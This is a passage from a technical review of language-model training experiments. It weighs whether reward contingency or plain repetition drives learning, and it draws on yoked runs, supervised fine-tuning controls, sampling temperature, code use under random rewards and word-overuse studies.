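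Instability from negative rewards probably does not explain the result. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a model on fixed data, training was stable only if no output had a negative reward. In Schulz's second experiment, six of every eight plays had negative advantages. In the contingent copy, these always fell on the same three sequences and repeatedly lowered their probability. In the other copy, they were spread over all four sequences, and chance rewards partly reversed their effect. Any instability should therefore have harmed the contingent copies more, but they did better.

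### Contingency or a consistent push

The table suggests an obvious alternative to contingency. Perhaps the later benefit comes from moving the weights a long way in one direction, and rewards are just one way to do that. The contingent copy's updates pushed towards BA 64 times in a row, whereas its twin's mostly cancelled out over time. A weight moves eight times as far in 64 equal steps in one direction as it typically would if each step went up or down at random. Schulz asks whether consistent training would be enough but leaves the question open.

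This experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Every batch contains exactly two BA plays, so the net push on BA in each update is 1.71 times the contingency in that batch. A different schedule would not separate them either if it kept two rewards and two BA plays per batch.

The difficulty goes beyond this schedule. A policy-gradient update uses rewards only to scale how much it pushes each answer's probability up or down. If two copies of a model start with the same weights and train on the same answers with the same advantages, they end with the same weights apart from numerical error, whether the advantages came from a reward rule or a list somebody typed in. So it makes no sense to ask whether contingent rewards would still help if every update stayed the same, because the resulting models would be the same too. Food can make a rat more active or less hungry, apart from any change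 in what it has learned to do. Rewards in this kind of training have no such side effects unless the model can read about its rewards in the prompt.

A push without contingency is easy to produce, however. SFT does it with no reward at all, and free rewards can do it if the learning rule does not fully subtract the average. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, analysed this in a model of the brain where the connections between neurons change with reward and neural activity:

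average change ∝ Cov(reward, activity) + γ × average reward × average activity

Here γ measures how incomplete the subtraction is. If rewards do not depend on choices, the covariance is zero and only the second term is left. When either average is fully subtracted, γ is zero and the connection stays the same on average. Otherwise each rewarded repetition strengthens it a little, regardless of what caused the reward. In a simulation with 10% of the average activity left in, a connection grew steadily until Loewenstein added a limit. Choices changed much less than the connections did, so a large, consistent change in the weights does not necessarily produce a large change in behaviour.

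Schulz's reference copies were also trained consistently, since every update trained them towards AB in the second game, but they learned the later task more slowly than the contingent copies. This is weak evidence that consistency is not enough, because the starting model had already learned AB, and supervised updates shrink as a model becomes certain of the answer. A fairer test would train copies without rewards towards an answer they had not yet mastered and make the total change in their weights as large as in the contingent copies.

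Part of the contingent copy's push may be unrelated to which answers earned rewards. In the second experiment, no reward followed a first answer of A, so all those plays had an advantage of −0.29. Suppose the written answers at the second turn were then half A and half B, while the copy itself would have chosen A 80% of the time. The mismatch term is −0.29 × (0.5 − 0.8), or about +0.09, which pushes the copy further towards A even though neither answer earns a reward at that point. In the noncontingent copy this term averages zero. Marek and Ryabinin remove it with score centering, which subtracts the average push at each token. With that correction, the covariance would be the only systematic difference between the two copies.

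Schulz suggests another experiment, in which a growing share of the rewards in a real training run goes to randomly chosen outputs. He expects later learning to slow as that share increases. This result would matter to anyone using an unreliable grader, but it would not distinguish between the two explanations, because making rewards depend less on the outputs also weakens the consistent push from training.

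An experimenter can keep rewards dependent on answers within every batch while preventing the pushes from adding up across updates. Suppose each batch contains two plays of each of the four sequences, and the rewards go to BA in one update, AB in the next, then AA, then BB. In each update, the rewarded sequence gets a net push of +1.71 and each of the others gets −0.57, so each sequence's pushes sum to zero over four updates. If copies trained this way learned later tasks no faster than noncontingent copies, the benefit would depend on pushes that keep the same direction over time. If they learned as fast as copies trained with one fixed rule, a consistent direction would not be necessary.

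## Supervised fine-tuning on matched data

Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards. An experimenter can save the outputs of a reward-training run and train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. If the copy then behaves like the reward-trained model, imitating those outputs was enough to produce the change. But the rewards may have affected which outputs the original run produced, so they can still influence the copy indirectly.

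### Reward information in the training data

Suppose a run on the two-answer policy rewards only A, and the probability of A rises steadily from 0.80 to 1.00, so 90% of the run's rollouts are A. The table lists datasets that an experimenter could take from this run or from its starting model. The third column gives the average change in the logit gap per example, in units of the step size, when a fresh copy of the starting policy begins SFT on each dataset.

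| Training data | Share of A | First average move | How the rewards affected the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts from the run | 90% | +0.10 | Earlier rewards changed later rollouts |
| Rewarded rollouts from the run | 100% | +0.20 | Earlier rewards changed later rollouts, and the filter removed every B |
| A random subset of the run, as large as the rewarded set | 90% | +0.10 | Earlier rewards changed later rollouts |
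| Rewarded samples from the starting model | 100% | +0.20 | The filter removed every B |
| Unfiltered samples from the starting model | 80% | 0 | Not at all |

SFT moves a policy towards the frequencies in its data, and in every row but the last the rewards have changed those frequencies.

Filtering is a form of reward. Of 100 samples from the starting policy, a filter for A keeps about 80, and each moves the gap by 0.2, for a total of 16. A policy gradient that scores A as 1 and B as 0 also moves the gap by 16. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point out the same equivalence for an algorithm they call 1–0 Reinforce, which samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. They also prove that filtering for correctness, which removes wrong outputs and preserves the relative frequencies of the correct ones, is the smallest change to a model's output distribution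 that makes every output correct.

A filter can therefore spread unintended traits, just as rewards spread hint-following. If half of a model's outputs are correct, and 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones contain code, keeping only the correct outputs raises the share with code from 20% to 30%. SFT on the filtered set would make code more common, even though no step of the training scored any output.

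*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) shows how much selection alone can improve a model. The researchers repeatedly trained a code-writing model on its own programs that had passed a filter, and varied the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct. Correct programs in the accepted set produced gains on new tasks at a roughly constant rate at precisions from 25% to 100%. This resembles the dose-response result of Rad and colleagues, except that the contingency comes from the choice of data instead of from advantages.

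The random subset in the table controls for the size of the rewarded set, but not for how often the copy trains on A. In a run of 10,000 rollouts, both would contain 9,000 examples, but the rewarded set would have 9,000 As and the random subset about 8,100. In real datasets, a filter also changes the mix of prompts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems. About a third of the problems were hard for the model, but only 7% of the answers that passed the filter came from those problems. Rewarded rollouts also tend to come from late in a run, when the model succeeds more often. A better random subset would take the same number of outputs from each problem and each stage of training as the rewarded set.

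The order of the rollouts can also carry reward information. If the experimenter shuffles all the rollouts from the run, SFT pulls the copy towards 90% A throughout. If the rollouts stay in their original order, the share of A rises as training continues, so the copy can end close to 100% A.

### The matched clone

Schulz ran a control of this kind alongside the first yoked experiment. Each clone trained by supervised updates on the answers a contingent copy had sampled, in the same order but without the rewards for individual plays. Compared with the reference copies, which had done no reward learning, the clones gained 3.35 more points on the later task and the contingent copies gained 3.81 more.

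Rewards changed which answers the contingent copy gave, and training on those answers changed its weights. The clone trains on the same answers without the rewards, so its 3.35 points show how much of the later benefit practice can produce once the answers exist. The other 0.46 points might come from the way rewards weighted individual plays. However, 3.35 lies inside the 95% interval for the contingent copies' advantage (3.29 to 4.34), so the clones may not have fallen short.

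The contingent copies practised BA so much because it earned rewards, whereas their yoked twins mostly abandoned it. Without the contingency, most of that practice would not have happened. Practice is therefore one way contingency affected later learning, and the clone measures how much effect can come through practice. For this reason, 3.35 should not be attributed to repetition alone, as if contingency explained only the remainder.

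The clone's updates also differ from the original's, even though the frequency and order of the answers match. When a contingent copy answers BA on all eight plays and earns eight rewards, the rewards don't push it in any direction, but a clone that is still uncertain trains towards BA on every play. If one of the eight plays goes unrewarded, the contingent copy's update makes that BA less likely, while the clone's makes it more likely. A clone could therefore overshoot the original, so the similar totals may hide offsetting differences.

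A second clone, trained on the yoked copy's answers, would make the result easier to interpret. If it learned the later task as fast as the first clone, almost any supervised practice at the game would be enough to produce the benefit. If it learned more slowly, the benefit would depend on which answers a clone practised, or how consistently. The penalty for answering B first would still affect the second clone indirectly, because it had shaped the yoked copies' answers.

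### Unfiltered samples and temperature

Unfiltered samples from the starting model contain no reward information, so they are the natural choice for a repetition control. But SFT on them is neutral on average only if they follow the policy's own distribution, and common sampling settings change that distribution.

Temperature divides the logit gap. At a temperature of 0.5 the two-answer policy's gap doubles from 1.39 to 2.77, and the share of A becomes

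0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

SFT on these samples initially moves the gap by +0.14 per example, almost as fast as the +0.16 from rewarding A alone. Once the policy chooses A 94% of the time, a second round of sampling at temperature 0.5 gives 99.6% A. Two rounds of self-imitation can therefore nearly eliminate B without any reward. The first round raises accuracy from 80% to 94% if A is correct, and lowers it from 20% to 6% if A is wrong.

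A temperature of 2 has the opposite effect, giving 67% A, so SFT makes the policy more even. Truncation excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, which raises the share of common ones. The sampling rule sets these altered frequencies, and more training would bring the policy closer to them. An experimenter who overlooked the sampling settings could mistake the resulting change for a repetition effect.

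Several passes over the same samples can change a model even at temperature 1. Suppose the two-answer policy answers each of 1,000 prompts once, giving about 800 As and 200 Bs, and SFT continues until the model has memorised these answers. The model now gives one answer to each prompt with near certainty. The overall share of A is still about 80%, but entropy on each prompt has fallen from 0.50 to almost zero. This is a repetition effect in the strict sense, because it comes from further passes over fixed data and involves no reward. An experimenter who measured only the share of A would miss it.

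In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested unfiltered self-training on a large scale. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty and one-line responses, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without checking whether any program worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's single-attempt solve rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained 2.1 to 7.5 points. The instruct models were trained for 2,500 updates on 32 examples each, or about eight passes over the data.

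These gains needed no verifier, but repetition is not the only possible cause, because the researchers deliberately changed the temperature and truncation. When they searched over settings without truncation, the score depended mostly on the product of the training and evaluation temperatures, and was best when that product was about 1.2. The two-answer policy shows why the temperatures multiply. Training on samples taken at one temperature divides the gap by that temperature, and sampling from the trained model divides it again by the evaluation temperature.

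Truncation raised the scores further. The best run in this search reached 49.7%, with a training temperature of 2.0 and only the ten most likely tokens kept at each step. No run without truncation did as well, including at a training temperature of 1, the setting closest to a pure repetition control.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to truncation, which removes unlikely errors where the syntax permits only one sensible token, and to a high temperature, which keeps several approaches available where more than one would work. Changing the original model's evaluation temperature does not achieve both effects, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% whatever the temperature. Training raised the share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts from 31.1% to 54.1%, which would be surprising if it had merely concentrated probability on the most common solution.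 These results are good evidence that a large improvement does not require reward, but the improvement seems to depend on how Zhang and colleagues reshaped the samples as well as on training on them.

### Wrong and incomplete solutions

SFT on wrong answers should show whether a gain depends on correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) tested models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on mathematics and programming. Training on model-generated reasoning could improve accuracy even when every example ended in a wrong answer, and it often worked better than training on correct solutions written by people.

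This result cannot mean that imitating errors helps in general. If A is correct and a filter keeps only Bs from the two-answer policy, each example moves the gap by −0.8 and correct answers become rarer. A long incorrect solution may still help because SFT trains on every token, and a solution that fails at its last step may contain nine good steps before it. *Shape of Thought* offers this explanation and also suggests that generated text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student model would write. In support of these explanations, paraphrasing human solutions to resemble the model's own style improved results, and adding more errors steadily worsened them.

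*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) compared training on three selections of a weaker teacher model's solutions. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0% after training on all of the solutions, 53.5% after training on the correct ones and 50.3% after training on the wrong ones. In another teacher-student pairing, training on only wrong solutions raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 30.7% to 43.8%. Correct final answers therefore helped, but a student could improve substantially without them. The comparison does not isolate repetition, because the solutions also train the student to reason like another model. The selections may also differ in size, because the full set contains both of the others.

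Mao and colleagues applied SFT to OLMo 2 checkpoints using worked arithmetic solutions, either complete or with the numbers masked in both the question and the solution. The complete solutions became effective at earlier checkpoints than the masked ones, which had their strongest effect later. Their checkpoint scan showed a similar order for true and random rewards.

SFT has no clipping and does not compare rewards within a group, so the resemblance suggests that those parts of GRPO are not the whole explanation. But masked solutions still show the model how to set out a calculation, which random rewards do not. They also differ from what a reward-trained model sees, because that model trains on its own rollouts and not on supplied solutions. The evidence is only qualitative. Mao and colleagues recovered 22 checkpoint values from an earlier figure showing the best SFT scores. They had no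 results for individual runs and could not establish that the training budgets matched those of the reward experiments.

### Comparisons of reward training with SFT

Most comparisons of GRPO with SFT change the outputs as well as the training rule, so they do not isolate repetition. A comparison in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The paper studies how much of a model's earlier ability each method destroys.

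| SFT model and its comparison | Outputs used for SFT | Same outputs | Same order | Same number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz: clone and contingent copy | The contingent copy's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues: SFT on GRPO data | Data generated during the GRPO run | Largely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues: Self-SFT and GRPO | The starting model's correct answers | No | No | Unclear |
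| Shenfeld and colleagues: SFT and GRPO | Correct answers from other models | No | No | No |
| Chaudhry: filtered SFT and GRPO | The starting model's correct answers | No | No | No |

None of these comparisons gave each output the same push under both methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reward training preserved a model's earlier abilities better than SFT at similar performance on a new task. But SFT used one solution per question, from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, while GRPO sampled 64 answers per question from the model itself. The researchers tried many learning rates and batch sizes and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. This is a reasonable way to choose a method, but it does not match the number or size of updates.

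Their narrower comparison on science questions helps explain the difference. The 1–0 Reinforce algorithm, which never penalises a wrong answer, preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. An algorithm that used stored answers and did penalise wrong ones behaved more like SFT. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on where the answers come from than on whether wrong ones are penalised. Correctness still influenced all four methods, either through a score or through the selection of data, so the comparison does not show what happens when training ignores correctness. Testing that would require a fifth method that samples from the current model and trains on every answer equally. According to the policy-gradient formula, the average update would then be zero.

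Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so that 0 and 4 are both correct for an image of an 8. Two SFT datasets with different but always correct labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, which counting correct examples would not have revealed. In both cases, the distance between the trained and original policies on the new task predicted the forgetting. When they applied SFT to the outputs of a reward-trained network, the resulting network matched the first one's trade-off. The outputs were therefore enough to transfer what the first network had learned from rewards, but this does not show that the rewards were unnecessary.

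Chen and colleagues matched the data more closely. For Self-SFT, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model and kept the correct ones. Their GRPO runs also sampled five answers per prompt. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Both methods ran for two epochs, but Self-SFT reused the same answers in the second epoch, while GRPO sampled new ones and also trained on incorrect answers. When the researchers drew new samples for SFT at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent. Repeating answers from the starting model may therefore cause much of the forgetting, although resampling also changes which answers the model trains on.

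SFT on the data from the GRPO run came close to matching GRPO, with slightly smaller gains on the target task and slightly more forgetting. As with Schulz's clone, most of the result remained when the second training run used no rewards. In both cases, though, the data still reflected the effects of rewards, which had changed the later outputs of the original run.

SFT can outperform reinforcement learning when its data contain the right answers. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), where models had to produce the correct calls to software tools, SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 settings that used the same dataset for training and testing. When the datasets differed, GRPO won in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was less than one point. These results are weak evidence about the value of repetition, because SFT shows the model correct answers, while GRPO only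 scores answers the model has already written.

Chaudhry's comparison is the best check on the number of updates. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with filtered SFT and with GRPO on the same counting problems, using the same verifier and three runs per condition. For the easy and mixed sets, each method sampled 19,200 answers. The curated set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the starting model solved sometimes but not always. Before training, the model scored 67.3% on the test.

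| Training problems | Method | Updates | Tokens trained on (millions) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Filtered SFT | 6,920 | 47.2 | 65.9% |
| Easy | GRPO | 300 | 12.4 | 74.3% |
| Mixed | Filtered SFT | 1,992 | 15.9 | 69.6% |
| Mixed | GRPO | 300 | 23.0 | 78.8% |
| Curated | Filtered SFT | 1,664 | 13.4 | 66.9% |
| Curated | Filtered SFT, resampled twice | 1,963 | 16.7 | 70.1% |
| Curated | GRPO | 300 | 20.6 | 77.8% |

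On the easy problems, filtered SFT made 23 times as many updates as GRPO and trained on almost four times as many tokens, yet accuracy fell slightly. Too little repetition therefore probably doesn't explain its poor result. Poor tuning probably doesn't either, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for each SFT dataset and only one recipe for GRPO.

Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems, which filtered SFT rarely trained on. GRPO samples all the problems about equally often and gives rare successes larger advantages, whereas SFT weights every accepted answer equally. GRPO also learns from failures and samples from the current model at every step. Resampling twice closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between filtered SFT and GRPO on the curated set, but the experiment does not show how much each of the other differences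 contributed.

Chaudhry's reward control changes fewer things at once. With the same mixed problems, recipe and random seed, GRPO reached 78.7% with correct rewards and 47.7% with random ones. Random rewards left the model 19.6 points below its starting score, so much of the 31-point difference reflects harm from training on them. Each result comes from a single run.

SFT on the saved rollouts from the GRPO runs would close the main gap in this design. One copy of the model could train on all 19,200 rollouts in their original order, another on only the correct ones, and a third on a random subset matched to the correct ones by problem and stage of training. If the first copy reached about 78%, imitating the rollouts, including the failures, would be enough to reproduce GRPO's accuracy. If only the copy trained on correct rollouts reached it, selection by reward would still be necessary, even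 though the rewards had already improved the rollouts.

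## Counting tokens and past choices

Researchers can also use training records to test which better predicts later behaviour, the number of times a token or choice occurred or the rewards that came with it. This takes few resources, but because they manipulate nothing, a third factor may explain the patterns they find.

### Two tokens in 1,000 rollouts

Suppose a model generates 1,000 rollouts for one prompt, and 500 of them receive a reward of 1. Token A appears in 600 rollouts and token B in 100.

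| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded rollouts with the token | 300 | 90 |
| Unrewarded rollouts with the token | 300 | 10 |
| Chance of reward with the token | 300/600 = 0.50 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Chance of reward without it | 200/400 = 0.50 | 410/900 = 0.456 |
| Contingency | 0 | 0.44 |
| Advantage-weighted count | 300 − 300 = 0 | 90 − 10 = +80 |

The advantage-weighted count is the token's net push. Because half the rollouts earn a reward, each advantage is +1 or −1.

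Training repeats A six times as often as B. If repetition alone made tokens more likely, A's probability should rise more than B's. The policy-gradient formula instead predicts that B's probability will rise and A's will stay the same on average. A researcher who counted only rewarded rollouts might wrongly conclude that the rewards favoured A, because A appears in 300 of them and B in 90.

Pooling rollouts from different prompts can create a contingency that has no effect on training. Suppose 500 of the rollouts answer easy problems, with a 90% success rate, and 500 answer hard ones, with a 10% success rate. If B appears only on easy problems, it can still have 90 rewarded uses and 10 unrewarded ones, and the pooled contingency is still 0.44. But on easy problems the success rate is 90% with or without B. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so if each easy group has a 90% success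 rate, a success has an advantage of +0.33 and a failure has −3. B's net push is then 90 × 0.33 − 10 × 3 = 0. Advantage-weighted counts avoid this error because they use the same comparisons as the algorithm.

### Predicting later probabilities

Correlating each token's count with its probability at a later checkpoint is a poor test of repetition. A starts in 60% of rollouts and B in 10%, so A will probably still be more common after an update that does nothing to A. A better test predicts the change in each token's log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a rollout contains the token divided by the chance that it does not:

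change in log-odds = a + b × (count − expected count) + c × net push

The expected count is the number of rollouts multiplied by the token's probability before the update. The coefficient b estimates the effect of repetition, and c estimates the effect of reward. In SFT, which has no advantages, b should be positive because the policy moves towards the frequencies in its data. In GRPO on a model's own samples, c should be positive and b close to zero, unless clipping or some other bias interferes.

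A model's own samples provide little information about b, because their counts stay close to what the policy predicts. A's count will typically differ from 600 by about 15, and B's from 100 by about 9. A researcher would need many tokens and many updates to detect an effect of such small surpluses.

The same regression could help explain a random-reward run. Even when reward doesn't depend on whether A is chosen, coin tosses typically give A a net push of about 15, up or down. If the tokens that become more common are those with a positive net push, chance rewards can explain the change. If tokens that were already common become more common whatever their net push, something else must be the cause, perhaps clipping or repetition.

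Counts and rewards become hard to separate once the policy shifts. The table shows what happens to B as it becomes more common, assuming the chance of reward stays at 0.90 with B and 0.456 without it.

| Share of rollouts with B | Count in 1,000 rollouts | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 500 | 238 |
| 90% | 900 | 114 |

Between the first two rows, the count and the net push rise together. The early rewards caused the higher count, and the higher count makes the next net push larger. A regression on totals for the whole run could attribute some of reward's effect to repetition. Holding the total count constant would not fix this, because it would remove the part of reward's effect that came through extra practice. Using short intervals between checkpoints reduces the problem, but the regression then estimates the effect of a few updates rather than the whole run.

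### Code in mathematical answers

Shao and colleagues measured code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by searching its MATH-500 answers for the string "python". The share of answers containing it rose gradually under random rewards, from 65.0% to as much as 95.6%. The other rewards raised the share to around 90% within 15 steps, but it later fell under ground-truth rewards.

The first version of the paper gives two figures for the accuracy of answers without code before training, 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the overall score. Answers with code made up 65% of the total and were 60.9% correct, so the overall score would be 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4, which matches, while 35.0% would give 51.8.

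The researchers then sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. The table gives the net change in correct answers, calculated from their group sizes and accuracies.

| Code before → after | Problems, random rewards | Change in correct answers | Problems, ground truth | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes → yes | 268 | −9 | 165 | +14 |
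| Yes → no | 57 | +7 | 160 | +32 |
| No → yes | 142 | +64 | 72 | +36 |
| No → no | 33 | +16 | 103 | +62 |
| Total | 500 | +78 | 500 | +144 |

Problems that switched to code contributed 82% of the net gain under random rewards but only 25% under ground-truth rewards. The 58.3% that Shao and colleagues report is the average over all five rewards.

None of these percentages measures how much of the gain code caused, because the method credits the switch with every improvement on a problem that switched, even if the model would have solved the problem without code after training. A different calculation from the same answers gives a much lower figure. By step 150 of the random-reward run, 82% of answers contained code. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, the extra code would have raised the score by 5.6 points, or 36% of the 15.6-point gain. Most of the remaining gain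 came from the 90 answers without code, 72 of which were now correct. This calculation does not give the causal share either, because the model may have stopped using code mainly on easier problems.

Counts from another model fit a simple repetition effect less well. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Ground-truth rewards made code less common, even though the model had used it far more often than not, and switches away from code accounted for 93.9% of the model's average gain. *Mirage or Method?* reports a similar decline in code use on logic puzzles under ground-truth rewards, while random rewards had no significant effect on it. In both cases, code use changed as its relationship with correctness would predict.

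This relationship can also change during training. After 150 steps of training with ground-truth rewards, 82% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers without code were correct, compared with 74% of those with code. The rewards may have started to favour answers without code by then, which would explain why code use fell. But these figures combine problems of different difficulty, so the relationship between code use and reward may be different within each training group.

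### Prompting, rewarding and forbidding code

Shao and colleagues tested whether code improved accuracy by changing how often the models used it. Their simplest method was to begin every answer with a sentence proposing to solve the problem in Python.

| Model | Answers with code before | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
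| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The opening helped the two mathematics models, as expected, and harmed most of the others. Two results matched expectations less well. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 10 points even though it had never used code without the opening. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points, although it already used code in almost every answer. If the opening had only raised its code use to 100%, its accuracy should have fallen to about 39.9%, so the opening must also have changed how the model solved problems.

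In another experiment, the researchers rewarded any answer containing "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both mathematics models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt, and the other models improved little.

The researchers also added a ban on code to other rewards, so that an answer had to meet the original condition and avoid the string "python". With the ban, format rewards stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which supports the idea that their benefit came through code. Incorrect-label rewards still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, though the ban reduced their benefit on harder tests. Ground-truth rewards also still worked. Shao and colleagues suggest that training can bring out other useful habits, such as less repetition within an answer. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, whose code was usually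 wrong, the ban turned losses under format and incorrect-label rewards into gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.

These experiments are good evidence that code improves the mathematics models' accuracy, but they do not show why random rewards made code more common. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, which Chen and colleagues dispute. Rewarding or banning code cannot settle the question, because either one creates a contingency. If a ban applied to coin-toss rewards, answers with code would never earn a reward and the others would earn one half the time, a contingency of −0.5. A test of repetition would train two copies of the model on stored answers, with code in 30% of the answers for one copy and 90% for the other. Both copies would receive random advantages that average zero.

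### Overused words

Studies of overused words usually have less information, because few developers publish their training records. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts after 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The frequency of "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. ChatGPT also used the 21 words far more often than they appeared in collections of news, Wikipedia text and scientific abstracts. Its overuse is therefore unlikely to come from simply copying pre-training frequencies, although its training data are not public.

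Human feedback is another candidate, because raters compare responses and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. If raters slightly prefer responses with a certain word, the word has a positive contingency even if nobody notices the preference.

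In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for such a preference. They asked the base and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model to continue 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruction-trained model's. The percentage increase is very large, but the base figure represents only one or two occurrences. They then showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with more of the words whose use had increased. Participants chose that version 52.4% of the time, a small advantage that could still add up over a long training run.

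The result for "nuanced" went the other way. People chose the version with more of the favoured words in only 46.6% of pairs where that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. Their 2024 experiment found a similar dislike of abstracts that opened with "delve" but was otherwise inconclusive. Raters therefore don't always prefer the words that increased most. The two Llama versions also differ in more than human feedback, since the instruction-trained one had gone through SFT.

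SFT can introduce a verbal habit that later reward training reduces. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The word appeared after SFT, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a small rise, which researchers might have attributed to the rewards.

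"Serendipity" was rare in the model's post-training data as a whole, but a simulated random-word tool in the SFT data returned it 21 times, more than any other word. A count over the whole dataset would miss this, so researchers should also count words within the contexts where they appear. It is unclear whether those 21 examples caused the model's habit of giving the word. Two smaller models did not give it at any stage.

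Neither SFT nor DPO always leads to overuse. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a Mandarin construction that commercial models use 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. It also tests 12 open checkpoints, including SFT versions from five model families and DPO versions from two. Ten of the 12 used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) proposes that human feedback is probably the main cause of another habit, emphatic self-correction, but acknowledges that this is an inference. It compares human writing with instruction-tuned models and includes no base model.

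Testing the reward model (a network trained to predict people's preferences) gives more direct evidence of contingency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that four reward models all scored sentences containing a "rather than" clause higher than the same sentences without it. Removing the clause also removes content, so this comparison alone could exaggerate the phrase's effect on the score. For sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four models scored the original clearly higher than a control version. Even a clear difference in scores would show only that a reward could encourage the habit. Researchers would still need to know how often the phrase occurred in training and how its frequency changed.

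Some developers keep both kinds of record. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system whose team compares features such as emoji use in preferred and rejected responses, then tracks the same features in the model's outputs after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI used similar controls when it investigated its models' frequent mentions of goblins. It compared rewards for answers to the same problem, so differences between problems cannot explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creature words. It also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. Someone who saw only the outputs without the prompt might have attributed the rise to repetition, because those outputs did not receive the reward. OpenAI concluded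 that the habit had transferred from the rewarded condition, which is plausible because both conditions share the same weights. Its later search of the training data found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so word counts need checking by hand.

### Past choices in human experiments

Psychologists face the same problem when people choose repeatedly between options, because people tend to choose an option more often if it pays well, and so practise it more. Their usual solution is a regression that includes both past rewards and past choices. For options A and B, a simple version is

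log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b_r × reward + b_c × choice

The choice variable is +1 if the person last chose A and −1 if they last chose B. The reward variable has the same value if that choice earned a reward and is 0 if it did not. So b_r measures the effect of reward, and b_c measures the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome.

Omitting the choice variable can create a false reward effect. Suppose someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time and ignores rewards. After a rewarded A, they choose A 80% of the time, and after a rewarded B, they choose A 20% of the time. After unrewarded trials, split evenly between A and B, they choose A 50% of the time. A regression with only the reward variable fits these three figures perfectly, with b_r = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so reward appears to have a strong effect. When the regression also includes the choice variable, b_c is 1.39 and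 b_r is zero.

Comparing how often people repeat rewarded and unrewarded choices does not always separate habit from the effect of reward. Suppose someone chooses A on 80% of trials out of habit, whatever happened before, and choosing A is rewarded 80% of the time while choosing B is rewarded 20% of the time. Most rewards then follow A, which the person was likely to choose again anyway. They repeat 76% of rewarded choices and only 50% of unrewarded ones, even though rewards have no influence on their choices. Analyzing A and B separately avoids this error, because after choosing A they choose it again 80% of the time whether or not it was rewarded.

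A reward effect can also be mistaken for repetition. If someone responds to rewards from the last ten trials but the regression includes only the latest reward, the choice variable may pick up the effect of the older rewards. A good analysis therefore includes several earlier trials for both past choices and past rewards.

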